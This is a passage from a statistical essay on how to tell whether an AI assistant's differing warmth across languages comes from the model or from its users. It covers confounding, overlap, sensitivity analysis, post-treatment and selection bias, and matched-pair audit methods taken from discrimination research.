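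### What Anthropic's controls leave open

Anthropic added its controls to separate Claude's behavior from "differences in what users were asking about or how they asked". In *One Model, Many Personalities*, the newsletter writer hilaryan concluded that the remaining differences "cannot be explained away by people in different languages simply asking different things". This strong conclusion requires ignorability to hold given task, topic and user-expressed values.

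The two-language example shows what could go wrong. Suppose some users seek reassurance, and the assistant responds to this the same way in both languages. It replies warmly to 90% of their advice requests and 50% of their feedback requests, compared with 60% and 20% for other users. For both kinds of request, two thirds of A's users seek reassurance, compared with one third of B's.

| Kind of request | Users seeking reassurance | Other users | Average in A | Average in B |
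|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Feedback | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

These averages match the log exactly. Adjusting for the kind of request leaves a gap of 0.10, even though the model effect is zero for every user. The log would contain the same numbers if all users were alike and the model were 0.10 warmer in A. An analyst who knows only the language, the kind of request and the warmth of the reply could not distinguish the two situations, however many conversations the log contained.

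Anthropic's controls, which include a label for the values users express, are better than the one in this example. That label may partly capture users' search for reassurance. *Values in the Wild* found that Claude tended to support prosocial values such as "community building", resisted "moral nihilism", and often reframed personal values when people asked for advice. Without a control for users' values, Claude would probably have seemed more supportive in languages whose users expressed more prosocial values, as if the language itself caused the difference.

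A yes-or-no label does not record how strongly a person expresses a value. Two founders' messages might both be labeled "feedback", "business plan" and "ambition", though one founder writes three nervous paragraphs about having left a steady job and the other pastes in a spreadsheet and asks for the weakest assumption. A warm reply to the first and a rigorous reply to the second would be reasonable in any language. For this to explain the gap between Hindi and Russian, nervous messages would have to be more common in Hindi than in Russian among requests with the same labels. Nobody has shown that they are, but in the donated ChatGPT histories, the language people used was related to emotional expression even within some topics.

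Anthropic found that replies differ between languages even among requests with the same labels. To the extent that the labels are accurate, differences in labelled tasks or topics can't fully explain this gap. But requests with the same labels can still differ in other ways, and those differences could produce some or all of the gap. They could also hide a larger model effect, if users of a language that makes the model's replies warmer tend to write in a way that discourages warmth.

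### Overlap and the language of the text

Describing each request in more detail would reduce this problem but make overlap harder to achieve. Adjustment requires overlap, which means that each kind of request occurs in every language being compared. Formally, the propensity score must lie strictly between 0 and 1 for every combination of features in the log. Gaebler and colleagues describe this as every case having a "twin" that differs only in the feature under study. For example, a Hindi speaker's request that the assistant use *tum*, a familiar form of "you", has no twin in English.

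*Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows that adding covariates can make ignorability more plausible but overlap harder to satisfy. A longer list is more likely to include the confounders, but it also makes a person's group easier to predict. Many estimators need strict overlap, meaning that every score lies between some positive number η and 1 − η, so that no group of requests is too rare in either language. With many covariates, strict overlap requires the two groups to be nearly balanced on average across all of them, unless the covariates are strongly correlated. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls that a strong requirement for observational studies.

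Comparing languages is an extreme case of poor overlap. If the covariate is the message itself, the script usually shows whether it is Hindi or Russian, so the propensity score is 0 or 1 and no Hindi message has a comparable Russian one. An embedding that puts Hindi business plans in one region and Russian ones in another causes the same problem, but the analyst may not notice it.

Two results from D'Amour and colleagues can be used to check overlap. Under strict overlap, where every propensity score lies between η and 1 − η, no classifier can predict the group from the covariates with accuracy above 1 − η. Even without strict overlap, the share of cases with scores in that range is at most (1 − a)/η, where a is the accuracy of the best possible classifier. For example, if the groups are languages and software can identify a conversation's language from its embedding 99.9% of the time, then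 at most 0.001/0.1 = 1% of conversations have scores between 0.1 and 0.9. An analyst who trimmed the log to those conversations would discard nearly all of it, and the estimate would describe only the unusual conversations that remained.

Using many labels can cause the same problem. Suppose an analyst controls for 339 yes-or-no labels, the number of values on Anthropic's condensed list, and each applies to 55% of conversations in one language and 45% in the other. A single label is a weak predictor of language, but if the labels vary independently, together they identify the language about 97% of the time, and only about 9% of conversations have scores between 0.1 and 0.9. Real labels are correlated, so fewer conversations would fall outside that range. A regression would still return an estimate, but the estimate would rely heavily on extrapolating from requests in one language to requests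 in the other.

The choice of estimand can make overlap easier to achieve. D'Amour and colleagues note that an effect averaged over one group requires only that its members have counterparts in the other group. Estimating how Hindi users would have fared in English requires an English counterpart for each kind of Hindi request, and the English log is large and varied. Estimating how English users would have fared in Hindi is harder because it requires Hindi counterparts for every kind of English request, including kinds that hardly anyone writes in Hindi.

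Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, propose a compromise between adjusting for raw text and adjusting for coarse labels. One of their examples is the effect of writing politely, where a reader can tell from the text alone whether it is polite. They discard whatever in the text reveals only the politeness and keep what also affects the outcome. To do this, they train a language model to predict each text's outcome twice, once as if the text were polite and once as if it were rude. The analyst then adjusts for these two predictions instead of the text, by estimating a propensity score from them and applying a doubly robust estimator.

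Gui and Veitch tested the method on 10,685 Amazon reviews of music, with simulated outcomes so that they knew the true effect. With strong confounding and little noise, their estimate was off by 0.059 on average when the true effect was 1, while an estimate that used only the outcome predictions was off by 0.376. Their 95% confidence intervals were still too narrow, containing the true effect in 57% to 87% of trials depending on the setting, but the intervals from outcome predictions alone contained it in at most 2%.

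They also analyzed real complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely to get a response within 15 days before adjustment, but 20 points more likely after it. This shows that confounding in a text can be strong enough to reverse the sign of a raw comparison.

The method would be harder to apply to languages. Polite and rude complaints share most of their vocabulary, so a model trained on both can reasonably estimate how a polite complaint would have fared if it had been rude. Hindi and Russian messages share very little vocabulary, so the estimate would depend on how well the model relates meanings across languages. Gui and Veitch also hold constant any feature of the text that depends on both the treatment and the writer's other intentions. The Hindi choice between *aap* and *tum* is such a feature, and English lacks it,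 so overlap fails again on a feature that matters for warmth.

### How strong an unrecorded difference would have to be

Even when an analyst cannot rule out an unrecorded confounder, it is possible to calculate how strong one would have to be. Cinelli and Hazlett's method, which Gaebler and colleagues use, measures its strength by two shares. One is the share of the variation in language that the confounder explains after the recorded features have done their part. The other is the share of the variation in replies that it explains after both the recorded features and the language. Cinelli and Hazlett's robustness value, RV, is the level that would reduce the estimated gap to zero if both shares reached it:

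RV = ½ × [√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²]

Here f is the absolute value of the gap's t-statistic divided by the square root of the degrees of freedom. The degrees of freedom roughly equal the number of conversations. If both languages have the same number of conversations and the recorded features do not predict the language, f is half the gap, measured in standard deviations.

For a gap in warmth of 0.20 standard deviations between two languages, about half as large as the difference in caution between Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, f = 0.10 and RV = ½ × (√0.0401 − 0.01) = 0.095. With 15,500 conversations in each language, the t-statistic is about 18, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. But a confounder that explained 9.5% of the remaining variation in both language and warmth would account for the whole gap.

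These percentages are easier to judge if we translate them into a trait that some users have and others lack. Each row below describes a trait just strong enough to produce a gap of 0.20 even if the model had no effect.

| Users of A with the trait | Users of B with the trait | Increase in warmth due to the trait | Variation in language explained | Variation in warmth explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
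| 55% | 45% | 2.0 SD | 1% | 99% |
| 60% | 40% | 1.0 SD | 4% | 24% |
| 67% | 33% | 0.6 SD | 11% | 8% |
| 75% | 25% | 0.4 SD | 25% | 3% |

To explain the gap, a trait that is only slightly more common among users of one language would have to determine almost everything about the warmth of the reply, which is not credible. With the shares from the reassurance example, the trait would only have to raise warmth by 0.6 standard deviations. That is a large effect for a single trait, but perhaps not when the trait is asking for warmth. Several weaker traits could also add up to the same gap.

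Cinelli and Hazlett recommend using the recorded features as a benchmark for how strong an unrecorded factor could plausibly be. Gaebler and colleagues applied this benchmark to 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county, where prosecutors charged Black suspects 0.8 percentage points less often than similar white suspects. An unrecorded factor as strong as criminal history could not have changed the sign of this estimate, but one as strong as the alleged offense could have. A factor as strong as all the recorded features other than the offense could have moved the estimate to more than 13 points.

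For the Claude study, the values users express are the natural benchmark for omitted user traits, because those traits are probably similar in kind. Suppose Hindi and Russian users expressed different values, but controlling for those values barely changed the gap between the two languages. An omitted trait would then need to be considerably stronger than anything in the value labels to explain the gap. If the control instead halved the gap, a better description of the users would plausibly shrink it further.

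### What adjusted logs do well

The requests in a log come from people who wanted an answer, and they include some that no researcher would think to invent. The log also shows how common each kind of request is, so an analyst can report a gap for the mix of requests that Hindi users make.

Logs also show how users object, explain themselves and change the subject over a whole conversation, which a set of prepared opening messages cannot. They are also large enough to search for differences that nobody predicted. For example, few researchers would have thought to test whether candor stands out in Dutch, as Anthropic found.

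Sampling three models at once also lets researchers compare the gap between Hindi and Russian across models. If a user trait caused the whole gap, and all three models had similar users and responded to the trait in the same way, the gap would be about the same size for each model. A gap in only one model would be evidence against that explanation, but not conclusive evidence, because a model that responded twice as strongly to people seeking reassurance would show twice the gap while still treating the same request alike in both languages.

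## Controls and samples that the model has already influenced

Adjusting for differences between users assumes that the model did not cause them. In a long conversation it may have caused some, because people react to the replies they get. A post-treatment variable is a feature that the language or the model's earlier replies have already influenced. Controlling for one can remove part of the model effect, and selecting conversations by one can also distort the comparison.

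### Before or after the reply

Timing distinguishes a post-treatment variable from a confounder. Suppose a founder writes in the opening message that the business has used up their savings. The model cannot have prompted this, because it has not yet replied. If such messages are more common in Hindi than in Russian, the analyst should hold the feature constant. Another founder might mention the savings only after a sympathetic first reply, perhaps because of that reply. A labeller could mark both conversations "financial worries", which would hide the difference in timing.

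In the following example, the users of languages A and B are alike and open with the same requests, but the first reply is warmer in A. As a result, 60% of A's users go on to disclose feelings, against 30% of B's. In both languages, later replies are warm 80% of the time after disclosure and 40% of the time otherwise. The overall rates of warm later replies are:

A: 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.64

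B: 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.52

The model causes the entire gap of 0.12, since the two groups would have behaved alike after the same first reply. But an analyst who controls for disclosure will report no gap, because the rate in both languages is 0.80 among users who disclosed and 0.40 among those who did not.

Zero is the right answer to a narrower question, which is whether the model treats identical histories alike at the later turn. Even that answer can go wrong if an unrecorded trait affects both disclosure and the later reply. Suppose half the users of each language are open by temperament and half are reserved:

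| Users | Disclose in A | Disclose in B | Warm later replies after disclosure | Warm later replies otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 90% | 50% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Reserved | 30% | 10% | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The overall figures are still 60% and 30% for disclosure, and 0.64 and 0.52 for warmth. But people who disclose after a cool first reply are more likely to be open by temperament than those who disclose after a warm one, so open users make up 83% of those who disclose in B and 75% in A. Controlling for disclosure now makes the assistant look about 0.03 colder in A, although it is not colder to anyone there. Statisticians call this collider bias, because the first reply and the user's temperament both affect the variable that the analyst holds constant.

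### Values that users express along the way

Anthropic uses labels for the whole conversation to control for the values users express. The control is useful because Claude tends to mirror those values, but users may also respond to Claude's. A user whose plan Claude has just praised may write back with more enthusiasm than one whose assumptions Claude has questioned. The label combines the values a user arrived with and those Claude's replies drew out, so it is partly a post-treatment variable. Labels for task and topic can have the same problem, because a conversation about a business plan may turn into one about the founder's marriage.

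If warm replies mainly encourage users to express warm values, this control makes the model's effect on warmth look smaller than it is. The error can also take other forms, as in the collider example. Single-exchange conversations avoid the problem because the user's only message comes before the reply.

Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, tested whether an assistant detectably affects what its users write. They trained language models on real users' messages to simulate users. Each simulated user pursued the same goals with three assistants. The researchers then trained a classifier to identify the assistant from the user's messages alone. They repeated this for 17 combinations of simulated user and source of goals.

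| Text available to the classifier | Average accuracy in telling two assistants apart (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| User's message, single-turn conversations | 50.1% to 50.7% |
| User's messages, multi-turn conversations | 51.3% to 55.4% |
| Assistant's replies | 98.8% to 99.2% |

The user's messages reveal nothing about the assistant in single-turn conversations and a little in longer ones. If a single yes-or-no feature accounted for the 55.4%, it would be about 11 percentage points more common with one assistant than with the other, compared with the 30-point difference in disclosure in the example above. An 11-point difference in disclosure would produce a gap of about 0.04 in later warmth, and controlling for disclosure would hide that gap.

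These figures are a rough guide at best. The classifier was simple, and on another task in the study a more thoroughly trained version was 7 to 11 points more accurate. The conversations were in English and had at most four replies. A lonely person may also respond to warmth more strongly than a simulated user with a set goal. The study shows that assistants can influence the variables an analyst might control for, but not how much this affects a comparison between Hindi and Russian.

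### Which conversations enter the sample

Selecting conversations by something the replies influenced can cause similar errors, even if the analyst controls for nothing. Suppose a study scores the second reply, and so keeps only conversations in which the user wrote back. In each of two languages, A and B, half the users are upset and half are calm, but the data has no label for this. Upset users always write back. Calm users write back 80% of the time in language A, where the first reply is warmer, and 20% of the time in language B. In both languages, the second reply is warm 80% of the time for upset users and 40% of the time for calm ones.

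| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that continue | 90% | 60% |
| Upset users among those who continue | 56% | 83% |
| Warm second replies | 0.62 | 0.73 |

The assistant looks colder in A because its warm first reply kept more calm people in the conversation. If the second reply really were 0.11 warmer in A, the same selection would hide the difference.

Anthropic kept only conversations with a subjective task. Such a filter is a problem if it uses the whole conversation, because the model's replies can then affect which conversations are kept. Someone who asks how to format a résumé might, after a friendly reply, ask whether to leave their job, and that conversation would enter the sample. Another conversation that began with the same question but got a less friendly reply might stay factual and be excluded.

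In studies of consenting users, it matters when they consented. Users of WildChat, a free chatbot service set up to collect conversations for research, agreed before they started. If the people who agree differ between languages, the analyst has to adjust for an ordinary difference between users. ShareGPT contains ChatGPT conversations that people chose to publish after reading the replies. If Hindi speakers mostly share encouraging replies and Russian speakers mostly share clever ones, the shared conversations will differ in warmth even if the replies as a whole do not.

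Matching conversations on broad labels may not correct for users' selection of which ones to share. Using only the users' messages, Suh and Chang could tell English WildChat conversations from ShareGPT ones 86.2% of the time. After they matched the two collections on task, topic, type of follow-up and length, accuracy was still 83.2%. The collections also differ in period and recruitment, so selective sharing may not be what distinguishes them.

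The choice of sample can also change a comparison between models. Suh and Chang gave simulated users 100 math problems to solve with two assistants. With users trained on WildChat, the assistants succeeded 9.6% and 10.0% of the time. With users trained on ShareGPT, they succeeded 24.8% and 14.4% of the time. A researcher who used only the WildChat users would have concluded that the assistants were about equally good.

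### The dispute over police records

The best-known debate about this kind of selection concerns race and policing. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, point out that police records include the people officers stopped but not those they saw and let pass. Suppose officers stop white civilians only for serious crimes such as assault, but stop minority civilians whatever they are doing. The white civilians in the records will then pose a greater threat on average, and officers will use force against a larger share of them, so the records will appear to show bias against white people. Adding control variables often cannot fix this, because nobody can tell which minority civilians would not have been stopped had they been white.

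Knox and colleagues correct for the problem by estimating ρ, the share of stops of minority civilians that would not have happened to a white person in the same situation. In those cases a white person would have experienced no force, but the usual comparison assumes the rate of force found in actual stops of white civilians. For minority civilians whom police stopped, the corrected effect of race is therefore:

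usual gap + ρ × rate of force in stops of white civilians

Police records alone provide almost no information about ρ, so the researchers derived a value of 0.32 for Black civilians from an earlier study of New York. They applied the method to about 5 million stops in the city between 2003 and 2013. The estimated share of uses of force against Black and Hispanic civilians that were discriminatory rose from 10% in the usual analysis to 39% in the corrected one. The correction assumes, among other things, that officers never stop a white person they would not have stopped if that person had belonged to a minority. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2026) report in *Corrigendum* that a coding error had set ρ to 0.35 instead of 0.32 for Black civilians in one table, which slightly changed the table's figures but not the conclusions.

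Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020) also found that ignoring the selection may severely understate the disparity, in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*. They warn that the effect of race among people already detained can differ greatly from more familiar causal quantities, and prefer a risk ratio that is easier to interpret and needs weaker assumptions.

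Gaebler and colleagues replied that selection does not always prevent researchers from studying later decisions. An arrest happens before the prosecutor perceives the person's race, so it is not a post-treatment variable for the charging decision. The remaining risk is an omitted confounder. They concede that police use of force is a harder case, because the same officer decides whether to stop someone and whether to use force. It is hard to imagine the officer's perception of race changing between those two decisions.

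*Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) answers this reply by calling its key assumption, subset ignorability, a "knife-edge" condition. Suppose officers stop minority civilians for jaywalking or assault but white civilians only for assault. Even if race were otherwise random, the assumption would require officers to use force equally often against jaywalkers and assailants. If minority and white civilians also differed in unrecorded ways before the stop, the bias from selection would have to exactly cancel the bias from those differences.

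This objection is convincing when the decision-maker knows things that the researcher does not, such as how suspicious the officer felt. It is weaker when the researcher has everything the decision-maker read. If a prosecutor decides from the case file alone and the researcher holds the file constant, the researcher never compares a jaywalking case with an assault case, so the estimate doesn't depend on biases canceling out.

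An assistant resembles the officer in that the same model writes every reply. But it responds only to its input, so at each turn it is in much the same position as a prosecutor with a file. Selection therefore need not bias an estimate of how language affects the next reply, provided the researcher can hold the full history constant and the log contains all of the model's input, including any hidden reasoning or notes from earlier chats. That estimate would still omit the first reply's effect on which users continued.

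The correction for police records does not apply directly to conversations with an assistant. Zero force is a real outcome for a person whom the police let pass, but the warmth of a second reply is undefined if the user leaves after the first. Medical researchers face this problem when patients die before the outcome can be measured, and *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) mentions this among several parallels.

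One solution is to measure the share of all opening requests that lead to a warm second reply. In the example of upset and calm users, this share is 0.90 × 0.62 = 0.56 for A and 0.60 × 0.73 = 0.44 for B, so the assistant no longer looks colder in A. This measure combines warmth with the chance that the conversation continues. It also requires a record of the conversations that ended early. An AI company's log already contains these conversations unless someone filters them out, whereas Knox and colleagues propose using highway cameras to record the cars that police do not stop.

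### Remedies and their costs

The simplest safeguard is to take covariates only from the user's first message. Anthropic could label the task, topic and values expressed there, and apply its filter for subjective tasks to the same text. This would leave more confounders unrecorded, because many people open with a greeting or a vague request and explain themselves later. Even the first message may reflect the model's influence, since someone who has used an assistant for a year may have learned from its earlier replies how much to confide.

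Scoring only the first reply avoids the effects of users' reactions and estimates the first-request gap, but it misses behavior that appears only later. For example, Anthropic found that Claude's candor in Dutch included admitting its errors, which it can rarely do before a user has questioned an answer. A developer who wants to know what users experience over a whole conversation needs to score the later replies too.

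If neither restriction is acceptable, the analyst can report results with and without the doubtful control. In the disclosure example, the gap is 0.12 without it and zero with it. Both results would appear if A's users were more inclined to disclose, whatever the first reply. They would also appear if 45% of A's users would have disclosed after a first reply as cool as B's, and the warmer reply persuaded another 15%. The model effect for A's users would then be 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.06. To choose between these explanations, the analyst has to look at when people disclosed. If the results with and without the control barely differ, whether to include it matters less, though both could still be wrong because they omit some other feature.

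### Leaving out a control that belongs

An analyst worried about post-treatment bias may stop controlling for the user's values altogether, which can be just as damaging. If 60% of A's users and 30% of B's disclosed their feelings in the opening message, the 0.12 gap would be entirely a user-population effect, but without the control the analyst would attribute all of it to the model.

Gaebler and colleagues' simulation of arrests and charges shows that a control can be legitimate even if discrimination has influenced it. The simulated officers were more likely to report a drug deal if the suspect was Black, even when the behavior was the same. The reports still belonged in the analysis because the prosecutors relied on them, and the arrested Black suspects were less likely than the white ones to have been dealing. In all 25 combinations of police and prosecutor bias that the researchers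 tried, omitting the reports made the prosecutors look less biased than they were, and including them removed the error.

The opening message is comparable to the police report. Many things may have shaped it, including the user's experience with earlier replies, but it was complete before the model read it. A study of the first reply should therefore control for the message's content.

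## Matched-pair audits in discrimination research

An analyst who adjusts a log has to find Hindi and Russian requests that happen to be alike. In a matched-pair audit, the researcher instead writes requests that are alike except for one feature. Economists and sociologists developed the method to study hiring and housing, where adjustment had the same problem as it does with logs. Earlier researchers compared the earnings of different groups, controlled for whatever measures of productivity they had, and attributed the remaining gap to discrimination. As Neumark (2012) points out in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, critics could always reply that the measures had missed something.

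### From testers to written applications

In an in-person audit, two testers with similar résumés apply for the same job or ask about the same apartment. Researchers train them to act, speak and dress alike. In *The Mark of a Criminal Record* (Pager, 2003), pairs of same-race testers applied for entry-level jobs in Milwaukee, and one member of each pair reported a felony conviction. *The Edge of Stigma* (2014) tested a weaker signal, an arrest for disorderly conduct that had not led to a conviction, at 300 entry-level jobs.

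The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman criticized such audits in 1993. The Urban Institute, a research organization in Washington, had told its testers during training that discrimination was pervasive, which may have led some of them to act in ways that produced the expected result. Two testers also never match exactly, and once the researcher has made everything else equal, a small difference in manner can decide who gets the job.

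Correspondence studies replace the testers with fictitious written applications. Researchers usually signal the applicant's group with a name, and they record whether the employer calls back. These studies can't measure who gets hired, but the researchers control everything the employer reads. Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, count more than 80 field experiments on discrimination in 23 countries since 2000.

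If a researcher builds all the written applications from a few templates, the results hold only for those templates. Lahey and Beasley (2016), in *Technical Aspects of Correspondence Studies*, give the example of employers who turn down older applicants only when the applicants lack computer experience. A study whose templates all mention computer experience would find no age discrimination by these employers. Lahey and Beasley wrote a program that draws each line of a résumé at random, which also stops research assistants from unconsciously giving one group the better applications. An audit of an AI assistant would have the same weakness if every request began with the same polite opening.

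### Two studies of names

Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements with résumés under distinctively Black- or white-sounding names. They generally sent four to each job, two with stronger qualifications and two with weaker ones. In the 4,784 applications that Neumark reanalyzed, employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names. The rate for Black-sounding names was 3.0 to 3.3 percentage points lower, depending on which other résumé and neighborhood features the analysis included.

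For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. Distinctively Black names reduced the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points on average. The standard deviation of this gap across companies was 1.9 points, so a company one standard deviation below the average had a gap of only 0.2 points, and one above it had a gap of 4.0. There was no clear average gap by gender, but the standard deviation was 2.7 points because some companies favored men and others favored women. An audit of an assistant that looked only at the average could similarly miss an effect if writing in Hindi made replies warmer for some kinds of request and colder for others.

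### The within-pair difference

The analysis of a matched pair is simple. Give each application a score of 1 if the employer calls back and 0 if not, and subtract one score from the other. The estimated effect is the average of these differences. The 300 employers in *The Edge of Stigma* responded as follows:

| | Called back the tester with an arrest | Did not call back the tester with an arrest |
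|---|---|---|
| Called back the tester without an arrest | 60 | 39 |
| Did not call back the tester without an arrest | 27 | 174 |

The difference is 1 for 39 employers, −1 for 27 and 0 for the other 234, so the estimate is (39 − 27)/300 = 0.04, or 4 percentage points in favor of the tester without an arrest.

Only the 66 employers who chose one tester over the other provide evidence about the direction of the effect. If the arrest made no difference, each of them would be as likely to choose either tester, and the split would resemble 66 tosses of a coin. McNemar's test, the standard method for such pairs, compares the actual split with that expectation:

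(39 − 27)² / (39 + 27) = 2.18

Chance alone would produce a value at least this large about 14% of the time. The number of employers who treated both testers alike affects the size of the estimate. With the same counts of 39 and 27 among 3,000 employers, the gap would be 0.4 percentage points instead of 4.

Let p₁₀ and p₀₁ be the shares of pairs with each kind of unequal outcome, here 0.13 and 0.09, and n the number of pairs. The standard error is:

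√{[p₁₀ + p₀₁ − (p₁₀ − p₀₁)²] / n} = 0.027

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about −1 to 9 points. The article calls the effect "modest but nontrivial", but these counts alone are not enough to determine its direction.

In an audit of an assistant, a researcher would count the requests that get a warm reply only in Hindi and those that get one only in Russian. Some pairs will differ by chance because the assistant's replies are partly random. If a request has a 50% chance of a warm reply in each language, half of its pairs will differ on average, even with no model effect. These chance differences go in both directions, so they tend to cancel out, but they make the estimate noisier.

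### What the estimate assumes

The average difference is an effect of the signal only if the two members of each pair differ in nothing else. Written applications come close to meeting this condition, although a name can suggest an applicant's social class as well as race. The condition is much harder to meet when a request is written in two different languages, because the versions share almost no words.

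The recipient also has to notice the signal. If half of the employers never look at the name, the estimated gap will be about half the gap among those who do. The timing matters too. *Audit Experiments of Racial Discrimination and the Importance of Symmetry* examines emails to legislators in which the sender's address reveals race but only the body of the message reveals other attributes. Legislators can react to race by leaving the email unopened, but they can react to the other attributes only if they open it, so comparing the effects of race and the other attributes is biased. The article proposes either making every signal visible before the email is opened, or writing an email that everyone is equally likely to open and putting every signal inside. A model receives the entire message before it replies, so this asymmetry does not arise.

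One test must not affect another. An employer who receives two similar applications may compare them or become suspicious. If only a few people apply, the two may also compete for the same interview.

Finally, the tested cases have to resemble the cases of interest. A correspondence study covers only advertised jobs that accept written applications, and its fictitious applicants have whatever qualifications the researcher gave them. The choice of qualifications can limit the scope of the result and even reverse its sign.

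### Equal averages and unequal spread

Heckman and Siegelman showed that the group an employer appears to favor can depend on the quality of the résumés the researcher sends, even if the employer considers both groups equally good on average. An employer sees part of what makes a good worker on the résumé and has to guess the rest. Suppose the employer invites anyone who seems likely enough to exceed some threshold of overall quality, and believes that the unseen part varies more in group B than in group A. If the résumés are weak, an applicant needs a very good unseen part to qualify, which the employer believes is more common in B, so the employer will appear to favor B. If the résumés are strong, only a very bad unseen part disqualifies an applicant, which the employer also believes is more common in B, so the employer will appear to favor A.

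The argument carries over to an assistant if replies have an underlying degree of warmth and the labeller marks a reply "warm" when it exceeds a threshold c. Let m be the average warmth of replies to a request and s their spread, measured as a standard deviation. If warmth follows a bell curve, then:

probability of a "warm" mark = Φ[(m − c) / s]

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. In the following example, languages A and B have the same average, but the spread is 1 in A and 1.5 in B.

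| Average warmth of replies | Marked "warm" in A | Marked "warm" in B |
|---|---|---|
| One unit below the threshold | 15.9% | 25.2% |
| At the threshold | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| One unit above the threshold | 84.1% | 74.8% |

A researcher who sent only requests for blunt criticism, which rarely get warm replies, would conclude that the assistant is warmer in B, while one who sent only messages from lonely people would conclude the opposite. Replies might well vary more in a language with little training data, where the model could be less consistent. Labeller errors could have a similar effect.

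Neumark regards a gap that comes only from unequal spread as an artifact, because it depends on how good the researcher made the applications, and real applicants vary far more than fictitious ones. This view is slightly too strong for an assistant. People who send requests like those in the top row get warm replies more often in B, so the first-request gap is correct for those requests. It does not show that the assistant is warmer in B in general.

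### Correcting for unequal spread

Neumark's correction uses a feature that changes the outcome in both groups, such as an academic honor in hiring. For an assistant, the feature could be a sentence in which the user mentions a hard week. Suppose this sentence moves the average from one unit below the threshold to one unit above it. The four rates are then those in the top and bottom rows of the table.

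The calculation first converts each rate to its position on a standard bell curve. In A, 15.9% and 84.1% correspond to −1 and +1, so the sentence shifts replies by 2. In B, 25.2% and 74.8% correspond to −0.67 and +0.67, a shift of only 1.33. If the sentence adds the same amount of warmth in both languages, the shift is smaller in B because the spread there is larger, by a factor of 2/1.33 = 1.5. Multiplying B's positions by 1.5 gives −1 and +1, the same as A's, so the average warmth is the same in both languages.

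In general, with x equal to 1 if the message has the extra sentence and 0 otherwise:

rate in A = Φ(βx − c)

rate in B = Φ[(βx + γ − c) / σ]

β is the effect of the sentence, σ is the spread in B relative to A, and γ is the difference in average warmth that the researcher wants to estimate. The four rates determine the four unknowns. A heteroskedastic probit model does the same with many features at once. If B's replies were 0.3 units warmer on average, its rates would be 32.0% and 80.7%. The raw comparison would show B ahead by 16 points without the sentence and behind by 3 points with it, but the correction would recover γ = 0.3 from the four rates.

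Most correspondence studies cannot use the correction, because they send applicants of a single quality. It also requires a threshold rule, a bell curve and, most importantly, a feature with the same effect in both groups. In the example, exactly the same four rates could arise if the spreads were equal and the hard week added 2 units of warmth in A but only 1.33 in B. The correction would then show no difference in average warmth, although the model responded less to the user's trouble in B.

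A researcher who measures several features can partly check the assumption. A larger spread should shrink the apparent effect of every feature by the same factor, so a feature whose effect shrinks much more than the others is suspect. Emotional cues seem likely to fail this check, since a model may have learned to respond to them differently in different languages.

Bertrand and Mullainathan varied the quality of the résumés, so their data suit the method. Stronger résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding ones. Neumark estimated that the spread was 1.15 to 1.37 times as large for Black applicants, although the data were also compatible with equal spreads. The correction raised the part of the gap due to how employers valued the applicants from 3.0 percentage points to between 5.4 and 8.6, but it also raised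 the standard error from less than 1 point to about 4. The evidence that the original study understated discrimination is therefore weak.

Neumark and Rich then applied the correction to all ten studies they could find with suitable data on race, ethnicity, immigration or sexual orientation. The estimates from housing markets barely changed, or still showed clear discrimination where they did. The authors suggest that landlords care about little besides the ability to pay, which the applications conveyed, so there was not much left to guess. In the labor market, all 13 uncorrected estimates showed discrimination and only six of the corrected ones did. A few of the 13 show how different the reasons were:

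| Applicants | Gap before correction (standard error) | Gap after correction (standard error) | Estimated relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern names, Sweden | −9.5 (0.9) | −10.2 (2.4) | 1.03 |
| Chinese names, Canada | −5.3 (0.7) | −13.1 (4.6) | 1.46 |
| Pakistani names, Canada | −7.3 (0.9) | −7.6 (7.8) | 0.97 |
| Turkish names, Belgium | −8.2 (3.4) | +4.4 (6.8) | 0.49 |
| Malay applicants, Malaysia | −15.2 (1.8) | +24.4 (10.8) | 0.11 |

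Gaps are in percentage points, and negative numbers mean fewer callbacks than the comparison group. The estimate for Pakistani names hardly changed. It lost statistical significance because its standard error grew almost ninefold, which is no reason to think the discrimination was spurious. The Malaysian estimate changed sign, but only if employers believed that unobserved traits varied about nine times as much among Chinese applicants as among Malay ones. That is hard to believe, and it seems more likely that one of the assumptions failed. The count of six out of 13 is therefore stronger evidence that these studies can establish little once this variation is allowed to differ between groups than that they overstated discrimination.

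Researchers who audit an assistant can send the same message a hundred times and measure the spread of the replies directly, which nobody can do with an employer. They can also avoid the threshold by scoring warmth on a scale and comparing averages, but only if a point on the scale means the same in both languages. Neumark notes that the problem is simpler for continuous outcomes such as price quotes. With either method, it helps to include requests that rarely get a warm reply, requests that almost always do, and some in between.

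### Matched pairs or separate samples

A researcher can also send each employer only one application, chosen at random, and compare average callback rates. Sociologists have long preferred matched pairs, partly because they expected pairs to require fewer tests. Whether they do depends on how much the outcome depends on the employer. In *The Edge of Stigma*, some employers called back both testers and many called back neither, so pairing removed a lot of irrelevant variation. With separate samples of 300 employers for each kind of tester, the standard error would have been 0.038 instead of 0.027.

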